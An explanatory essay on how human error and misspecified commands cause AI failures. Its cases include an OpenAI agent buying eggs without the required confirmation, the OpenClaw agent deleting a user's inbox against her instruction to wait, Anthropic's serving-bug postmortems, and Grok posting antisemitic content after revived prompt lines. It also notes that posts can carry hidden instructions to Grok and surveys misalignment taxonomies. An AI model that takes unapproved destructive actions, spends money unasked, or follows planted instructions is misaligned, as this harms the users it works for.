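# Human error and misspecified commands as causes of AI failures

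## What it means for an AI failure to be a human error

Many failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems start with a human error. A programmer leaves a bug in the code, a team trains a system on skewed data or rewards the wrong behaviour, or somebody gives a command without considering its consequences. When the system runs, the error causes harm, sometimes before anyone has noticed it.

In early 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave OpenAI's web-browsing assistant his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He wanted to know the price, but the assistant bought the eggs and had them delivered. The bill came to $31.43, according to *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. OpenAI had a safeguard that required the assistant to ask before buying anything, but this time it didn't ask.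 The company admitted the lapse to The Washington Post and promised stricter confirmation and better detection of ambiguous requests.

Fowler's wording was partly responsible for the purchase. "Find" normally means "look for", but a request about delivery, followed by an address, reads a little like an order. His instruction was underspecified, meaning that it left out something he took for granted, in this case that the assistant should not spend his money. People often give instructions like this, and OpenAI knew it, which is presumably why it included a confirmation step. The assistant bought the eggs only because the instruction was underspecified and the confirmation step also failed.

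Three roles recur in cases like this one. The developer builds or trains the system, the operator deploys and configures it, and the user gives it tasks. One company often holds two of the roles, as OpenAI did here. (Confusingly, OpenAI had named the product Operator.)

The core of the product was a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, so an engineer can't fix a bad answer by correcting a line of code. An agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model writes out an action, such as a click or a command to delete a file, then ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. This cycle repeats over many steps. A chatbot that misreads a request gives the user a bad answer, but an agent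 can also take an unwanted action, such as buying groceries the user didn't ask for.

### Errors, faults and failures

Engineers still don't agree on the terms for things going wrong. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international software standard in which an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, a fault is the form the error takes in the software, and a failure is the system's inability to do what it should within its limits. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference, instead uses "error" for a wrong internal state, which a fault causes and which may lead to a failure. It is simplest to use "error" for what the person did, "fault" for the defect in the system, and "failure" for the event in which the system doesn't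 do what it should.

A fault may not cause a failure right away. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until an input activates it, and by then the person who introduced it may be working on something else.

Two further points from the same paper apply well to AI. The first is that a system fails when it does not do what it is for, even if it matches its specification perfectly. The fault is then in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues concede that such failures are open to dispute, and that people may recognise them only by their consequences. The second point is that an outside fault, such as a user's bad input, can usually do damage only if the system already has a weakness. Fowler's wording, for example, would have done him no harm if the confirmation step had worked.

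Some researchers include human error in the definition of a fault. *TopoMap* (2025), a paper on testing deep-learning systems (the family to which language models belong), cites work by Humbatova and colleagues that defines a deep-learning fault as an inadequacy caused by a human mistake during development or training. This definition is reasonable for cataloguing bugs, but it can't help determine whether people are to blame, because it rules out other causes from the start. The claim that human error causes AI failures is meaningful only if a failure could, in principle, have another cause.

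### Slips and mistakes

The most useful distinction between kinds of human error comes from the British psychologist James Reason. It began with an error he made one afternoon in the early 1970s, which Darby (2014) retells in *Error Messages* from one of Reason's books. Reason was about to spoon tea into the pot when his cat howled for food. He opened a tin and spooned the cat food into the teapot.

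That was a slip, meaning that the plan was fine but the execution went wrong. In a mistake, the execution goes as planned, but the plan could not achieve its aim. Reason's formal 1990 definition, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces, describes a mistake as a failure of judgement in choosing an objective or the means to reach it. Developers can make this kind of error when building AI systems, because choosing objectives is a large part of that work.

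Reason thought mistakes were much harder to detect than slips, because it is often unclear what a good plan would have looked like. Mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time, and people may argue about them even after they are found. They are even harder to detect in software. A colleague can see at a glance that a programmer has typed the wrong file name. But suppose a team decides to score a system on how much users like its answers, and this turns out to be the wrong measure. The code still does what the team intended, so it will pass the tests the team wrote from the same plan.

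After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 Reason added violations, meaning deliberate breaches of a rule by people who intend no harm. At Chernobyl the operators first let the reactor's power drop too low, which was a slip, and then knowingly pressed on with their experiment against procedure. (A warning for anyone who reads further: Avižienis and colleagues use "mistakes" for unintended actions, which are closer to Reason's slips. Their "bad decisions" are closer to his mistakes.)

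### From intention to action

Between what a person wants and what an AI system does there are several steps, and an error can enter at any of them.

Human error can enter at the intention itself. Khlaaf objects that AI developers often treat a system as safe once it does what they intended. In one of her examples, a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn, and it could meet that requirement while cutting off everyone behind it. Safety needs a separate rule, and hers forbids the car from crossing a lane boundary if doing so would force other road users to brake, speed up or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Developers who wrote only the first requirement would get what they asked for, but they would have made a mistake in Reason's sense.

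Next, the person has to state the intention as a goal or a command. A misspecification is a goal, rule, reward or command that, as stated, differs from what its author wanted. It can be a slip, such as a mistyped number, or a mistake, such as an instruction whose consequences the author never worked out. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, warned of such mistakes in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which lists among its dangers that a user will issue a "poorly thought-through command" that looks disastrous in retrospect. The harm then comes through literal execution, which means that the system follows the wording of a command when its author would plainly not have wanted the result.

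Developers often have to state a goal as a number when they have no direct measure of what they care about. They then use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients might rank them by past medical spending, because it has records of spending but no direct measure of sickness. A proxy like this can work well for years and then fail for patients whose spending doesn't reflect how sick they are.

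People can also make errors in the next step, when they choose the training data and reward. A system that learns from examples will reproduce whatever they contain, including gaps and old prejudices that nobody meant to teach it. Developers also shape language models with a reward signal. Human raters, another model or an automatic check score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more frequent. If the raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, training will favour confident answers too. Most errors at this step are mistakes, but some are slips. Yampolskiy points out that flipping one plus or minus sign in the scoring formula could make a system meant to cure cancer try to maximise the number of cases instead. He was describing a hacker's sabotage, but a programmer could make the same change by accident.

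AI products also contain a lot of ordinary code. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 bug-related reports and code changes from 40 public agent projects and examined a sample of 385 faults by hand. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a mismatch in data formats, for example when a model's output doesn't fit the structure that the next program requires. Another 21.9% came from changes in outside software that the project relied on. About half of the faults in the sample therefore came from the connections between pieces of software. The figures cover only the developers' side, because the researchers excluded reports that were not bugs, some of which described users' mistakes in setting up the software.

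After the code is written, an operator chooses the model version, tools and permissions, and usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. Users normally don't see this prompt, and changing one sentence in it can alter the answers that everybody gets. Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program should have only the access its task needs. An operator who ignores this principle may see no ill effect for months, but any later error, whoever makes it, can do more damage.

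Finally, someone uses the system. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The instruction was unambiguous. The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more, and her instruction was lost. The agent deleted her entire inbox (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*) while Yue ran to her computer to stop it.

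Yue called it a "rookie mistake", and it was a mistake in Reason's sense too, because she followed her plan but the plan wrongly assumed that what held for a small inbox would hold for a big one. But if her account is right, someone else had designed software that could drop an order to wait along with old messages. That looks like the more serious error. Yue wasn't certain of the whole explanation. She had earlier deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

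### Goals that nobody gave the system

The usual contrast to human error is a machine that pursues a goal of its own. Yampolskiy's taxonomy, which also covers sabotage and environmental accidents, separates AI systems that become dangerous "by mistake", through poor design or use, from those that become dangerous "independently", by changing themselves. His main example of the second kind is a system that keeps improving itself until it drops its built-in rules and follows other aims. Careless commands belong under "by mistake", along with bugs and badly weighted scoring formulas.

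The line is less clear than this because Yampolskiy also lists misaligned goals under "by mistake", along with the drives for self-preservation and resources that a system might develop after release. He acknowledges that most of the problems would fit several categories. This overlap seems hard to avoid, because people choose the training data and rewards, so any bad goal a system acquires in training can be described as their error.

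*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by whether the AI knows it will cause harm. An AI makes a mistake when it causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Misalignment is when the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and "knowingly" is defined broadly enough to include a bias that a model has learned as a kind of instinct. Harm that results from a person's badly chosen reward could therefore be both human error and misalignment. The two descriptions are compatible because the first concerns the cause of the behaviour and the second concerns the state of the system when it does harm. Shah and colleagues say that their categories overlap.

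Consistency offers another test. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times over, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is error that repeats, as when a model picks the same wrong answer every time, and variance is error that changes from one attempt to the next. Variance's share of the total error runs from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where none is. In tests by Hägele and colleagues, this share rose the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though theVariance trend on hard questions was less clear. Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that future failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and that the steady pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. The models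 they tested date from 2025 and much stronger ones now exist, so the forecast needs checking again.

Scattered failures are poor evidence of a hidden goal. Consistent failures can still result from human error, because people choose the reward, and a bad reward will push a model in the same wrong direction every time. Checking whether failures are consistent can show that a system behaves as if it had a goal, but not where the goal came from.

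Whether a failure counts as human error has to be decided case by case. It makes sense to call it one if investigators can identify a specific act or omission (in a line of code, a scoring rule, a permission or a sentence in a command) that explains what the system did. To attribute the failure to an autonomous goal, they would need to show that the system steers towards the same outcome in different situations, even when people try to correct it, and that no instruction, reward or setting explains why. Many real cases will fall between the two, especially those that begin with a reward.

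For any documented failure, then, we need to establish where the error entered and whether a better system would have caught it. The best source on the first question is usually a postmortem, an organisation's published account of what went wrong and why, though the organisation has a stake in what that account concludes. The second question is harder because it concerns something that didn't happen. A better system could be a model that recognises what a person is likely to want, or something simpler, like a purchase button that the agent cannot press alone. The answer also determines who can prevent a repeat. Fowler could word his next request more carefully, but only OpenAI could repair the confirmation step for everyone else.

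## Programming faults in serving a model: Claude's degraded answers in 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first tell these complaints from the ones it always gets. By the end of the month they were too frequent and persistent to ignore, so Anthropic investigated and found three separate faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, gives enough detail to trace each fault from the code change to the bad answer.

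All three faults were in the software that serves the model, not in the model itself. This software carries a user's request to a machine running the model and turns the output into an answer. A fault in training code, by contrast, ends up inside the model, so restarting a server won't remove it. Although the three faults were ordinary software errors, one lasted a month.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own version of the code. InfoQ (2025) reports that developers who discussed the postmortem identified this arrangement as a difficulty. Two of the three faults affected only TPUs, which supports their view.

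### Requests on the wrong servers

The first fault appeared on August 5. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4, its mid-sized model, that could take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. A routing error sent some ordinary short requests to these servers. Anthropic says the servers handled short requests worse but doesn't explain why.

At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across servers, and accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong type of server. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The error affected far fewer requests on other companies' clouds, peaking at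 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

These averages understate how badly some users were affected. The routing was "sticky", meaning that a server that had answered a user would probably get that user's follow-up messages too. One programmer could therefore get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague saw nothing wrong. Anthropic began rolling out a fix on September 4.

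The second fault was easier to recognise. On August 25 Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to its TPU servers, and an optimisation meant to make them faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might get a reply with the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle. Others got Chinese characters, or code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when engineers undid the change. A simple program can detect Thai in an English answer, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

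### How the most likely word went missing

The third fault was in the step that picks the next word. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and treat each word as one token. The model might give Canberra a probability of 0.950, Sydney 0.030, Melbourne 0.015, and all other words together 0.005 (these numbers are invented).

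The serving software then cuts off the unlikely tail of the list and draws a word at random from the rest, in proportion to these probabilities. Without the cut, one of the thousands of absurd words in the tail would be drawn now and then. Anthropic makes the cut with top-p sampling, in which the software adds up the probabilities, starting with the most probable word, and stops once the total reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. At 0.99 the list above ends with Melbourne, since the first three words add up to 0.995. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw, and at zero the software always takes the most probable word.

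Going down the list in order requires sorting it, which is slow for a model that runs across tens of chips. Top-k selection saves work by picking out only the k most probable words, for some fixed number k. An approximate version is even faster but may get a few words near the bottom of the shortlist wrong. This hardly matters, because the software would almost never have drawn them.

Losing the most probable word does more harm. If "Canberra" drops off the shortlist, the software has to choose from the remaining words and will probably write "Sydney", even though the model had the right answer. The problem is worse when the model is more certain, because it then puts nearly all the probability on one word.

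Anthropic had seen this kind of failure in December 2024, when its engineers noticed that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable word at temperature zero. They added a workaround and later traced the cause to rounding. Claude's probabilities were in bf16, which stores each number in 16 bits, but part of the TPU is designed to work in 32 bits. The compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, could convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable word could then be using different numbers.

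*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that bf16, a 16-bit format, keeps only seven bits for the digits after the leading one. That leaves 128 possible values between 0.5 and 1, spaced about 0.004 apart. If two words have scores of 0.500 and 0.501, bf16 rounds both to 0.500 and the words tie. In 32 bits the values are only about 0.00000006 apart, so the second word still scores higher.

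This difference in precision could eliminate the highest-scoring word. Suppose one operation compares two words' scores in 32 bits and finds that the higher is 0.501. The next operation keeps every word that scores at least 0.501, but it checks 16-bit copies of the scores, which are both 0.500. It therefore discards both words, including the one with the highest score.

In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch. Believing this fixed the root cause, they also removed the December workaround. The new code went live on August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates). But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the approximate top-k operation, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, including a shortlist without the most probable word. The errors occurred only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests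 that a chip processes together).

This is what Avižienis and colleagues call a dormant fault. Removing the workaround was a mistake in Reason's sense, because the engineers carried out their plan as intended but had based it on a correct but incomplete diagnosis. The underlying bug was in the TPU compiler, not in Anthropic's code, and Anthropic had to take it to the engineers who had developed the algorithm. If the compiler had worked properly, removing the workaround would have been sensible cleanup.

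The bug was hard to pin down even after engineers suspected the right cause. Its behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the problem on its small model, Haiku 3.5, and reverted the change there on September 4. It reverted the change on Opus 3 on September 12, after user reports consistent with the bug. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reverted the change there too. They then switched to exact top-k, which they found no longer slowed things down as much as it once had, and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision.

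### Why it took weeks to notice

An operator quickly finds out when a service breaks, because failed requests produce error codes that a program can count. On June 16, 2026, Claude's mid-sized and large models began to return errors on around 10% of requests at 17:23 UTC, and Anthropic posted the first public notice in *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) at 17:29. In the worst hour of August 2025, a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests was misrouted, but these requests returned fluent text, and mediocre answers produced no error codes.

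Anthropic relied on evaluations, which are scored sets of test tasks, along with spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It admits that the evaluations were too noisy. On a hypothetical 500-question test where a healthy model scores 80%, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of those answers are wrong, the expected score falls by only 0.6 points. If 16% of requests are misrouted and 70% of those answers are right, it falls by 1.6 points. Neither drop would be noticeable in a single run. Anthropic also wasn't running its quality tests continuously on the live systems, where the routing went wrong, but it has since promised to do so.

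Claude often recovers from isolated errors, which made the tests less sensitive. A stray word early in an answer may do no harm by the end, so the answer can still pass a test that checks only the final result. This recovery is good for users, but it can make a better model harder to debug.

Systems that are working correctly can also give varying answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature zero, which should give the same output every time, on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model using bf16, a 16-bit number format, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of just over 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on that test disappeared. Rounding is again the cause, because different set-ups add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different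 rounded totals. In one example, the model gave "know" a 49.75% probability of being the next word and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different outputs on identical hardware by switching between two 16-bit number formats. Their best remedy that took little extra computation was to redo the last step in 32 bits whenever the two most likely next words had similar scores, which raised the rate of exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of chip. So different answers from two machines don't prove that either has a fault.

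Reading the bad conversations would have helped engineers find the bugs, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when they may look at what users write, especially if the user hasn't sent the conversation in as feedback. The limit seems justified, though it meant that engineers often couldn't see the evidence they needed. The evidence they did have was confusing, because three bugs were producing different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

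Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by quietly serving a worse model. In status notices that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog before the postmortem came out, the company denied that it ever lowers quality on purpose because of demand. Outsiders can't check this, and every percentage in the postmortem is Anthropic's own. Still, the postmortem gives dates, names the operation at fault and describes a test case that the compiler's engineers could run themselves, and that much detail would be unusual in a cover story. The users weren't entirely wrong about the motive, though, because two of the three faults involved optimisations meant to make the service faster. An earlier failure also began with an optimisation. In February 2024 ChatGPT produced word sequences that made no sense, and OpenAI (2024) traced them to a change that made calculations come out wrong on certain GPU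 set-ups.

### Later postmortems

OpenAI was soon investigating similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent. At the end of October, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Repeated compaction, the condensing of earlier conversation that also caused trouble for Summer Yue, made the agent less accurate. A bug in the sampling code made the model switch languages mid-answer in under 0.25% of sessions. An improved feedback command was especially useful because it let engineers trace a complaint to the machine that had produced the answer.

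The investigation missed a fault, even though a dedicated team spent a week looking for this kind of problem. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch (2026) says that in January 2026 he reported a fault OpenAI had shipped on October 1, in a security measure that ran before the rest of the program started. The fix came a day after his report. The fault can't explain all the autumn's complaints, because some date from mid-September.

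In April 2026 Anthropic published another explanation of quality problems, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the problems came from the product built around the model, not from the serving software. On March 4 the company had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long spells of thinking made the program look frozen. On March 26 it began to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the software do this at every turn instead of once per session, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had done things. On April 16 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more, and the quality of the code fell.

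Much of this had also happened the previous summer. The three changes reached different users at different times, the complaints at first looked like normal variation, and the evaluations didn't reproduce the problems. Several weeks of testing found nothing wrong with the new prompt, until engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines one at a time, and one evaluation showed a drop of 3%. This time, two unrelated experiments also made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce inside the company, so Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. OpenAI had reached the same conclusion about Codex six months earlier.

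The errors were more varied than in 2025. Only the March 26 fault was a bug. The lower default was a deliberate choice that Anthropic later called the wrong trade-off, and it is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit". LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accused the company of silently degrading the product for seven weeks. That is unfair to the first change, which Anthropic explained to users in a dialog box at the time. LeadDev's other complaint, that developers need a warning during an incident, is harder to answer, because a company that can't yet confirm a fault can still tell people that it is looking for one.

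The reasoning bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several layers of tests before release. Anthropic later had two of its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had the other code it needed for context, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic already knew the change was bad when it ran this test, and it didn't report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on good code.

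## Old instructions switched back on: Grok's extremist posts in July 2025

Grok is a language model made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI also owns the social network X and operates Grok there. Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply, often to check a claim or follow the news. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts, which xAI later traced to retired instructions that a code update had accidentally restored.

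### Sixteen hours

The update went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, according to xAI's statement of July 12, whose technical details the Dutch-language page *groks instructies* reproduces. It changed code "upstream" of the bot, apparently code that helps assemble the model's input, and unintentionally added a block of instructions that xAI had stopped using. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8 but didn't disable the bot until about 3:13 PM, a little over 16 hours after the update. xAI doesn't explain the delay.

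The best-known thread involved a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed in the Texas floods "future fascists". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok used an antisemitic meme about the surname and, when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, named Hitler. In another reply it described camps as an effective response. It also called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video-game villain. Sixteen members of Congress later complained to Musk that the bot had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*). A real Cindy Steinberg, who works for a US pain charity, had to announce that the account wasn't hers (TIME, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok's 'Horrific'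 Antisemitic Posts*).

### Finding the lines responsible

The revived block contained eleven instructions. Several were routine, such as answering in the language of the post, leaving out links and making clear when Grok was guessing. Others concerned attitude, such as being "maximally based" (internet slang for holding unpopular opinions without apology) and not deferring blindly to mainstream authority or media.

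To find out which of the eleven lines mattered, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove one part of a system and run it again to see what changes. Suppose, using invented numbers because xAI published none, that 60 out of 200 test replies to a hostile thread are hateful with all eleven lines in place. If deleting the line about links lowers the count to 58, the difference could easily be chance. If the engineers put that line back, delete one about tone and the count drops to 10, they have probably found a cause. Anthropic used the same method in 2026 to find the system-prompt line that had made Claude's code worse.

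The method has a blind spot. If either of two lines is enough to make the model imitate a thread, deleting one changes very little, and engineers have to delete both to see the effect. Lines that are harmless separately can also do damage together. xAI blamed three lines but didn't say whether any of them would have been enough alone:

- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
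- It should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

Whoever wrote the instruction about tone probably wanted Grok to answer a joke lightly and bad news seriously. But a language model continues the text it is given, which on X includes the thread. If the thread is full of hatred, a model told to reflect its tone may write a hateful reply. That reply then joins the thread, so the next time a user prompts Grok there, the model also has its own extremist post as an example to follow. xAI acknowledged that the three lines made the bot reinforce whatever leanings users had already triggered in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

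Other evidence fits this explanation. CBS News reported that Grok several times wrote that it had misidentified the person it called Steinberg, then returned to antisemitic remarks, sometimes in the same conversation. The blogger thezvi noted in *No, Grok, No* that it would still tell users that Donald Trump had gutted the National Weather Service, so it was not producing propaganda on every subject. Both observations suggest that Grok's output depended more on its context than on any settled view.

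Mirroring also appeared in a much larger collection of Grok's replies. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, gathered over a million posts from conversations with the bot between March and October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. Three people read the flagged replies and found that usually either a user had asked Grok to play a character or Grok had copied a user's own abusive style. In one case, a user swore at Grok and got a correct but profanity-filled explanation of why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water.

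These figures can't show how bad July 8 was, though. The classifier found no threats or identity attacks anywhere in the collection, even though it covers the months when Grok was praising Hitler. Migliarini and colleagues warn that the worst posts may have disappeared before they collected the data, so their rate is a lower bound. The collection is more useful for showing that mirroring happened outside those 16 hours than for estimating how often it happened.

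A coding error brought the old instructions back, and the model then roughly followed them. Restoring them seems to have been a slip, since apparently nobody at xAI meant to do it. The line about tone was an earlier misspecification, made before the July update, since its author plainly didn't want Grok to match the tone of a neo-Nazi.

### Other explanations

xAI's statement left out a change that anyone could see. The company publishes Grok's system prompt, and shortly before the incident it had added two instructions. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and the other told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims as long as it could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, cites a programmer who dated the change to Monday, July 7, while Czopek puts it over the July 4 weekend. On July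 4 itself Musk had announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly".

The new prompt, unlike the code update, could explain why Grok's replies were already getting worse over the holiday weekend, according to thezvi. Grok wrote that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and told a user that Jewish executives spread progressive ideas through Hollywood. If any of these replies came before 11 PM on July 7, the revived block didn't cause them.

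It is less clear that the new prompt could have produced "MechaHitler". thezvi was confident that the same permission to be politically incorrect would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected that xAI had also retrained the model. thezvi wrote this on July 9, before anyone outside xAI knew about the revived block, so the objection applies to blaming the public prompt and not to xAI's later account. Tests by The New York Times suggest that such edits had a real but limited effect. The Decoder's summary of those tests, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reports that the updates up to July 11 had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, but that it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

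xAI's own handling of the permission is hard to interpret. The company removed it from Grok 3's prompt after the posts, but it was in the prompt for Grok 4, the successor released on July 9 (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*). The later wording asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Perhaps xAI's tests had cleared the line, or perhaps Musk wanted to keep it anyway.

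On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. This matches xAI's finding about tone but shifts some of the blame to users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Users did try to provoke the bot, however, and thezvi points out that a post can carry invisible instructions to Grok, so a screenshot of a reply may not show everything that produced it.

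On July 12, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). The foundation model is the underlying language model, before xAI adds instructions. On the same day, xAI said in its statement that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

These two claims conflict less than they seem to. Instructions can trigger a behaviour, but the model has to have learned it from its training data. The revived lines don't mention Jews or Hitler, so the model must have drawn that material from its training or from the threads. Musk's explanation also helps with a question xAI left open. The word "deprecated" suggests that the lines had once been in regular use, yet xAI didn't explain why they hadn't caused a scandal then. Either something about the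 model had changed, or the old lines combined badly with newer ones. A user quoted by thezvi noticed that xAI had recently deleted lines urging caution about posts on X. An instruction to echo a thread would be more dangerous without those lines, though nobody outside the company has shown that this happened.

Other theories gave the prompt a smaller role. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* discusses the possibility that xAI had retrained Grok on replies to Musk's June request for "divisive facts", though retraining is expensive. It also cites a suggestion that the bot on X was already running Grok 4, since both tended to identify with Musk.

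The best evidence that Grok 3 wasn't retrained is that the private version of Grok seems to have behaved normally. xAI says that no other service using its models was affected, and thezvi, who had no reason to protect the company, had heard of trouble only with the public bot. If both versions shared a model, retraining it should have affected both. The public bot could still have been running a different model.

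Outsiders can't settle the question. They can read the published system prompt, but the block that xAI blames came from other code. They haven't seen that code, the ablation results or the training data, and they can't confirm which model was running. Grok's explanations don't help, because a model has no special access to its operator's code. Its explanation on July 8 cited "an earlier model iteration", and the one it gave after the apology cited deprecated code.

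xAI's account is probably right about what set off the worst posts. It explains when they began and why the private version was unaffected. It is less convincing as a full explanation because it doesn't cover the weekend's replies or explain why the model went so far on such slight instructions.

### The unauthorised change in May

xAI had already had trouble with the same bot's instructions two months earlier. On May 14, 2025, Grok started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals or taxes. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing a specific response on a political topic. Gruber (2025) pointed out that the company never said who.

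In this case, the instruction alone was enough to explain the replies. Informed Comment (2025) reports that independent researchers got similar replies by starting their own prompts with text that ordered the model to treat the genocide claims as true. In mid-May, Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, and xAI blamed an unauthorised modification for that too.

If xAI's version is accurate, the May change was a deliberate breach of the company's rules rather than a slip or a mistake. An employee had made a similar change in February, telling Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said that the employee "thought it would help" and that the company had reverted the change once users pointed it out.

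After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Both measures would help against a person who edits the prompt, but in July the text came in through a change to other code. A reviewer checking that change might have had no reason to think about Grok's tone. xAI also says it tests the bot end to end before releasing changes, including with the kinds of people who use X, but it doesn't say whether the July 7 update went through those tests. In their letter, Rosen, Lankford and colleagues asked which checks xAI had introduced after May and whether its tests had shown any warning signs before the July release.

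### Dead code at Knight Capital

Engineers have long known that leaving unused code in a live system is dangerous. The standard example is Knight Capital, a US brokerage that lost more than $460 million in August 2012 after a deployment error reactivated a function it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the sequence of events.

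The function, Power Peg, belonged to a program that split a customer's order into smaller ones to send to the market. A counter kept track of how many shares the firm had bought or sold, so that Power Peg would stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program. They didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

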